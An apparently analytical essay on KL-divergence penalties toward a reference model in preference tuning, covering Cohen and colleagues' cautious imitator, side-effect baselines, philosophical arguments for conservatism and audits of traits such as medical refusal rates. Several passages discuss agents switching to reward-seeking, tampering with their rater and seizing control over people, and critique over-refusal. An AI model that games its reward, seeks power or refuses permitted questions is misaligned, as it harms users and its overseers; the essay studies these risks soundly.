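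$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \text{cautious imitator}) \ge \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \text{person}).$$

If a policy is within a given budget of this reference, it is therefore also within that budget of the person. An ordinary imitation model can't guarantee this. If the person would never take an action, the reference gives it zero probability, even after an unprecedented event. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". An agent tuned with this reference must also be able to ask for help instead of acting, because in some situations no action is within budget.

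A setting α determines which hypotheses count as leading. The imitator keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all those that are at least as likely. If the true hypothesis has prior weight w, it stays among the leading hypotheses forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. With w at one in a million and α at one in 100 million, that probability is at least 99%. A smaller α is safer but keeps more hypotheses, so the imitator asks for help more often. The developer also has to guess w, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda have no general advice on how.

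The probability of asking for help provably falls toward zero over time, but the proven rate is very slow. In a toy example, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator considers 531,441 hypotheses about the agent and has an α of 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of recommendations, and no client quit. The theorem limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking for help. If all hypotheses start with equal weight, that limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to guarantee anything over 32,768 steps. The method worked far better in this example than the proof guarantees, but the example was small and the true hypothesis was among those the imitator considered.

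Cohen and colleagues couldn't test this kind of reference on a language model because nobody knows how to compute it, even approximately, at that scale. Training several models and taking the lowest probability that any of them assigns might be a start. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility. Models trained on the same data in the same way may well all miss the same possibilities, and taking the minimum wouldn't correct for that.

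*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) replaces the list of hypotheses with a measure of similarity between situations. Its agent asks a mentor for help when a situation is unlike any it has seen, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones. The paper proves that the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's while its requests for help become rare, even if some mistakes are irreversible. But progress can again be very slow. Ignoring constants, halving the guaranteed bound on the gap in average performance takes 16 times as many steps if one number describes a situation, and about 4 million times as many if it takes 10. Describing a conversation would take far more than 10 numbers, and someone would have to define which conversations count as similar.

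### How well the assumptions fit real systems

Real neural networks are not ideal Bayesian predictors, and they can become overconfident in unfamiliar situations. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2022) trained networks to imitate experts on simulated robot tasks, such as opening a door with a robotic hand. The networks predicted a range of possible movements, and this range shrank almost to nothing in situations far from the demonstrations, where it should have widened. A KL penalty then keeps the robot very close to a guess. If the reference's standard deviation is 1, moving the average by 1 adds 0.5 nats to the penalty, but if the standard deviation is 0.01, the same move adds 5,000. This made learning slow and unstable. The problem was fixed by using a different kind of reference, whose uncertainty grows away from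 the demonstrations.

An overconfident reference leaves an optimiser less room than the theorem predicts, but it isn't safe either, because the behaviour it strongly favours may be wrong. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some simple, stable control problems, any sufficiently simple imitator can make exponentially larger errors when acting than in training. These results concern robots with continuous movements, while language models choose among discrete tokens, so the comparison is only suggestive. The Mixtral experiment is closer to how language models are used, and its reference did leave room for behaviour that its human sources probably wouldn't show.

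The theorem also concerns a limit on divergence over the agent's whole life, whereas developers usually apply a penalty to each response. A chatbot that starts every conversation afresh would incur the penalty for switching to reward-seeking each time, which makes the switch less attractive. A penalty offers less protection when an agent runs for a long time. At β = 0.1, a switch with a Δ of 100 bits lowers the objective only once, by at most 6.9. If reward-seeking then earns 0.01 more per step, the gain offsets the penalty within 693 steps.

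As with heavy-tailed reward errors, the theorem shows that a bad policy exists within a small divergence of the reference model, but not that training will find it. Reinforcement learning can't directly reward a response to an event that never occurs in training, so the switch would have to come from an agent that plans ahead or from a general habit of seeking reward. This makes the theorem more relevant to capable, long-running agents than to a small model trained on single answers.

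The theorem matters for safety only if near-maximal reward is dangerous, and Cohen and colleagues take this largely from earlier work. They cite arguments that when resources are limited, optimising some of the things people value can ruin the rest, that optimal policies tend to seek power, and that an agent can keep high reward nearly certain forever only by controlling anything that might interfere, including people. These arguments don't apply to a model that answers one mathematics problem at a time, where the maximum reward means a correct answer. They are much stronger for an agent that acts in the world for years and could tamper with the system that rates it. The danger then comes from the optimisation rather than from the imitation model alone. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human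 extinction.

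## Arguments for and against conservatism toward a reference

A reference model could behave predictably in every situation and still be a bad model to stay close to. The value of staying close depends on the purpose of the penalty, which may be to keep the policy where reward scores are reliable, to update a prior belief, or to preserve a default norm.

### What a safe zone or a prior can justify

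If the reference marks a safe zone, a developer only has to trust it to mark a region where the reward model is accurate. A reference can do this even if it is verbose or preachy. Cohen and colleagues make the same point about the people their agent imitates, whom they trust to avoid particular bad outcomes but not necessarily in any other way.

This reading favours using the model that wrote the compared responses as the reference, and Munos and colleagues give another reason to do so. They show that a learned reward depends on the policy that produced those responses, even with unlimited data. In their example with three groups of people, response 2 beats 1, 1 beats 3 and 3 beats 2, each two thirds of the time. If the policy almost never produces response 3, the reward model scores 2 above 1 by 0.69. If the policy almost never produces 2, and produces 1 and 3 equally often, the reward model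 scores 1 above 2 by 0.35, even though people's preferences are the same.

If the reference is treated as a prior belief, it deserves trust if it is accurate, but it should count for less as evidence accumulates. Under the standard objective, adding raters doesn't reduce the reference's influence, so a developer who treats the reference as a prior should lower β as comparisons accumulate. A policy that samples answers according to the probabilities in a belief also gives the more likely of two answers only part of the time, which makes sense only where variety is useful in itself.

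Only the default-norm reading gives a reason to keep the reference model's tone, opinions or refusals for their own sake, and that reading needs a moral argument to support it.

### Knowledge nobody has written down

The best-known argument for conservatism comes from Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who attacked the French Revolution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservatism*, Burke held that institutions contain practical wisdom, passed on through culture and tradition, that people mostly can't put into words. G. K. Chesterton made a similar point with a parable. A reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road should find out why someone built it before tearing it down.

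A good response also meets many unwritten expectations. For example, people expect an answer in their own language, and they expect to be told bad news gently. Preference data probably contain few comparisons between responses that differ on these points, because nearly all the candidate responses already get them right. The reference may then be the only source of information about these expectations during training.

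Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned a version of this argument into an algorithm. In their example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase on the way. She has been walking around the room and the vase is still intact, which suggests that she cares about it. Suppose someone indifferent to vases would break it on 30% of crossings. The vase would survive ten crossings 3% of the time, so a robot that started out undecided should be 97% sure that Alice has been careful. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes an untrodden carpet beside a paved path, from which a robot can infer that people avoid the carpet.

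The algorithm simulates what Alice might have done before the robot arrived and finds the reward that best explains the present state. In small grid worlds, the robot avoided the vase, and it learned to harvest apples only from seeing some in a basket. Penalties on all changes did worse. In one world, a toy train needed a new battery, but the robot's instructions mentioned only the door. Under these penalties, supplying the battery counted as a side effect, so the robot let the train stop, while the algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train running. In another world, a penalty for any deviation from the initial state led the robot to break a moving train immediately to stop its position from changing.

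These experiments support only part of the case for a reference penalty. They show that existing conditions are evidence of what people want, but the algorithm uses that evidence to infer which features matter, whereas a KL penalty discourages changes to all of them. Existing conditions are also evidence only where people had a choice. When the vase stood where Alice would never have walked, the algorithm gave it almost no weight and the robot broke it. Similarly, demonstrators who never saw a question about inheritance disputes tell us little about how to answer one. On the other hand, a blanket penalty would protect the oxygen in the atmosphere, which people want although no human effort put it there. Shah and colleagues point out that their method would miss this preference.

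The philosopher C. D. Broad objected in 1913 that caution about unforeseen effects requires a reason to think they are more likely to be bad than good, and that no such reason exists. The best reply is that even if good and bad effects are equally likely, the bad ones can do more harm than the good ones remove. Suppose the harm from a trait is the square of its distance from the best level, and the reference model is 3 points away, so the harm is 9. A blind change of 1 point, equally likely to go in either direction, brings the harm to 4 or 16, an average of 10. This argument assumes that harm rises faster the further a trait is from its best level, which is plausible for verbosity but not for every trait. Training on an imperfect reward may be worse than making blind changes, because it favours whatever the reward overrates.

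Once someone knows which direction is better, however, a 1-point step reliably reduces the harm from 9 to 4. The argument therefore supports keeping traits that nobody has examined, but not traits that someone has examined and found to be flawed.

### Keeping things of value

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defended a bias toward keeping what has value, even when something of greater value could replace it. In his view, people can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of their own relation to it, and they should accept some things as given. A Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Finding Oneself in the Other* describes this bias as not absolute. Cohen declined to say how far practice should follow it, a stance that Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, partly disputes. A developer therefore can't use the argument to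 determine how large β should be.

Cohen's argument also transfers poorly to language models. Tuning doesn't have to destroy anything, because the developer can keep the old weights. And the argument is for keeping particular things, whereas a KL penalty keeps the new model similar to the old one. A city that replaces an old church with a similar new one hasn't kept the church. Someone who values a model for itself should ask the developer to archive it and keep it running, which doesn't require tuning its successor to resemble it.

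Other explanations of the bias fit some models better than others. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) notes that a consequentialist can explain many such cases by counting historical significance as a source of value, but a month-old checkpoint has hardly any history. In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Quigley (2024) argues that we have reason to preserve things because people are attached to them, and breaking an attachment is painful even when the thing itself has roughly neutral value. This reason can apply to an assistant, since users get used to its manner and companies build products around its habits. Henry Sidgwick and Joel Feinberg raised a related problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which is that reforming even unfair rules disappoints people who relied on them in good faith.

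Users' attachment to a model and reliance on it are good reasons for caution, but they apply to the version people have used. They support using the deployed assistant as the reference, rather than an SFT checkpoint that was never deployed.

### Conventions that people rely on

Agents that cooperate with people have a more practical reason to keep human habits. In a two-player game with opposed interests, such as chess, an agent can in principle learn to play perfectly by playing against itself. But *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that cooperation may allow countless workable conventions, of which people use only a few. For example, an agent that learned to communicate by talking only to copies of itself would almost certainly not learn English.

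Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, had addressed this with a KL penalty. They started with a model that imitates human moves and searched for better moves while penalizing departures from the model. They call the imitation model an anchor policy and describe staying near it as "desirable in and of itself", which is the clearest form of the default-norm reading.

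With the penalty, the search played better than imitation alone and predicted people's moves about as well or better. In chess, it predicted the moves of players rated 1900 with 54.3% accuracy, against 53.2% for imitation, and in Go the figures were 58.5% and 57.8%. It also won more than 85% of games against the imitation models. In Diplomacy, a board game, seven players compete for territory but need one another's support. Players in the version tested can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves. There, a penalty weight of 0.1 gave about the same accuracy as imitation and 1.4 times the score.

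Bakhtin and colleagues then added reinforcement learning and ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent. An even share of the score among the seven players would be about 14%.

| Agent | Training | Score among other agents | Score among people | Rank of 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a penalty toward human play | 28% | 27% | 1 |
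| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a wider range of penalty weights | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to the imitation model | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| DNVI | Self-play from a human start, no penalty | 15% | – | – |
| DORA | Self-play with no human data | 13% | 13% | 32 |

DNVI started from a model of human play but drifted away from it during training and scored only about half as much as the Diplodocus agents, so starting from human data was not enough. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than BRBot in games with people.

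The two Diplodocus agents themselves followed human habits fairly loosely. They modelled the players with penalty weights between 0.0001 and 0.1 but, after the first turn, chose their own moves with a weight of 0.0001. Raising a move's expected score by two percentage points multiplies its odds by about 1.2 at a weight of 0.1 but by e²⁰⁰ at 0.0001, so at the lower weight the human model has almost no influence over the choice among the moves considered. Much of the benefit probably came from correctly expecting other players to follow human conventions.

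Conversation also depends on conventions, and DeepSeek's R1-Zero broke one when it mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. The argument from coordination supports staying close to a reference that reflects how people communicate. This applies to the habits others rely on, but not to the reference's opinions on topics such as immigration.

### Where the reference gets its authority

Burke respected customs that generations had tested. An SFT model may be a few weeks old, and its habits come from scraped text, a small group of hired demonstrators and sometimes another company's chat logs. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Gordon Graham's similar objection to conservatism in general, that it can't avoid "connivance with evil" because it has no consistent grounds for rejecting a bad regime. The encyclopedia also quotes Kant, who said that politicians who claim to take people as they are should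 instead say "as we have made them". Kant's criticism also applies to a developer who trains a model to refuse medical questions and then defends the refusals as the reference's norm.

Burke's case for deferring to tradition applies to some of a reference model's traits more than others. Grammar, courtesy and ways of explaining things have survived long use by millions of people, and a base model learns them from its training text. A political stance that came from an instruction dataset has no such history. Burke also favoured gradual reform, and a moderate penalty for departing from the reference allows it, since a clear enough preference can override the reference. A trait's lack of history is therefore less serious where people compare responses, but the moderate penalty doesn't help where nobody does.

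### The reversal test

People often prefer the present state of affairs just because it is the present one. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some with reliable service and others with less reliable service at lower rates. About 60% of the first group and 58% of the second chose to keep the service they had, and fewer than 6% of either group chose the other group's service.

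The reversal test for status quo bias applies to anyone who thinks that changing a trait in one direction would be bad. If they think a change in the opposite direction would also be bad, they should explain why the present level is best, because a trait that can take many values is unlikely to be at its best level by luck.

Suppose a reference refuses 8% of ordinary medical questions. A developer who objects to both 4% and 12% needs a reason for 8%. Bostrom and Ord, whose main example is raising human intelligence, consider several possible reasons, and three of them apply here:

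- **Adaptation.** Evolution may have brought the size of the heart close to its best value. A refusal rate has a similar defence if the developer chose it after measuring harm and usefulness, but not if it came from old chat logs.
- **Transition costs.** The United States may be right to keep its units of measurement even if metric units are better. Changing a deployed assistant also disrupts its users, but the cost occurs only once, and before release it is close to zero.
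- **Risk.** Too few refusals might do far more harm than too many. This is a strong reason for caution with questions about dangerous doses and a weak one for questions about mild headaches.

A second version, the double reversal test, takes such reasons into account. Suppose a faulty system prompt would raise refusals from 8% to 12%, so the developer retrains the model to keep them at 8%. Later, someone corrects the prompt, and refusals will fall to 4% unless the developer retrains the model again. If the developer would let them fall, there is a strong case that reducing refusals to 4% would have been good in the first place. If the developer would retrain the model, they presumably have a reason to stay at 8% and should be able to state it.

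The strongest defence of the penalty is that the reversal test examines one measured trait at a time, while the penalty mostly affects traits nobody has measured. Changing those traits without measuring them can do more harm than good on average, even if none of them is at its best level. Another defence could draw on G. A. Cohen's view that someone can admit a change would be an improvement and still prefer to keep what exists. In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) consider whether this view raises a new challenge to enhancing human abilities. The view seems a poor defence of a refusal rate, which hardly anyone values for itself.

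### No baseline is neutral

The status quo can mean the present level of a trait, or whatever would happen if nobody intervened. Research on side effects shows how much depends on this choice. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied agents that should complete a task without needless damage. They subtract β times a measure of how far the current state of the world is from a *baseline* state, which plays the same role as the reference in preference tuning. They compared three baselines:

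| Baseline | What it compares the world with | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent arrived | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a diner can't eat it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent rescues a vase from a belt, collects the reward, then puts it back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its last action | On a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty |

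A penalty with a bad baseline can be worse than no penalty. On a scale where 1 is ideal behaviour, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world. Some penalties with the starting-state baseline reduced the sushi score to 0, and some with the inaction baseline reduced the vase score to 0. Stepwise inaction with a suitable measure of distance gave the best results across the main tests, but the winding road example shows that it isn't neutral either.

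A frozen reference resembles the starting-state baseline because penalizing departures from it also penalizes changes that ought to happen. After an election, for example, the penalty discourages the model from naming the new president. The closest thing to an inaction baseline would be a model that keeps learning from new text without preference tuning. It would learn the election result, along with any new faults in the text.

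A reference that resets during training resembles the stepwise inaction baseline and has a similar problem with delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a moving belt, by the time the vase breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Similarly, by the time training with repeated resets has made agreement with users' mistakes common, that agreement is part of the reference. Krakovna and colleagues handle delayed effects by simulating what would follow from each state if the agent then did nothing. This is easy in a grid world but would be hard for a language model in training.

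Because no baseline is neutral, being the usual choice is not enough to justify a reference model. This is not a reason to drop the reference altogether, since training without one still leaves a default.

### Close in probability, far apart in meaning

Staying close to even a well-chosen reference may not prevent harmful changes, because KL divergence doesn't measure what words mean. Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe together. The reference answers "not safe" 95% of the time and "safe" 5% of the time, and tuning makes the model always answer "safe". The divergence on that question is 3.0 nats. If such questions make up one prompt in a thousand, they add only 0.003 nats to the average. Now suppose tuning switches every answer to British spelling, which the reference uses 1% of the time. This adds 4.6 nats on every prompt, about 1,500 times as much as the dangerous change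 adds to the average.

Krakovna and colleagues faced a similar problem: a measure based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. They replaced it with *relative reachability*, which averages how much harder each possible state has become to reach, so greater damage brings a larger penalty. They also suggested learning from human feedback which states people value most. A similar measure for text would give more weight to reversing a medical warning than to changing a spelling. But it would need a model of what matters to people, and training could exploit that model's errors just as it exploits a reward model's.

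One argument for KL divergence is that it penalizes departures from the reference regardless of their meaning, so it can cover harms that nobody has listed. It also protects advice to which the reference assigns high probability. If the reference gave a dangerous answer once in a million times, always giving that answer would add 13.8 nats to the divergence on that question. At β = 0.1, the dangerous answer's reward would have to be about 1.4 points higher than the safe answer's for the two to become equally likely. The protection is weakest where the reference is uncertain, which may be where medical answers need it most.

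### What would make a reference defensible

A developer should state what the penalty is for, because different purposes call for different reference models. Using a stronger model from another company needs a separate justification, because that model may not have written the compared responses or be familiar to users. The developer should also state when the reason for the penalty would no longer apply, for example when new comparisons cover the current responses of the model being tuned.

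The developer should then audit the reference for traits that the penalty is likely to preserve, such as refusals, hedging, political stances and agreement with mistakes. The reversal test is a good way to examine each one. But an audit will miss rare behaviour. A behaviour that never appears in 3,000 sampled answers could still occur about once in a thousand, and at β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.5 would raise that rate to about 13%. The audit therefore has to cover the tuned model as well as the reference, and should include prompts unlike those in the preference data.

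If the audit finds a trait at the wrong level, the developer should make an exception for it, for example by collecting comparisons on that trait or by setting a limit like the no-amplification rule for sycophancy, but at a chosen level instead of the reference's. The penalty still has to cover the remaining traits. The people affected should have a say in the exceptions, because a small group of developers and contractors set most of the original levels. For the medical refusals, the developer would publish the 8% rate, ask patients and doctors whether it is too high, and train toward the rate they can justify.
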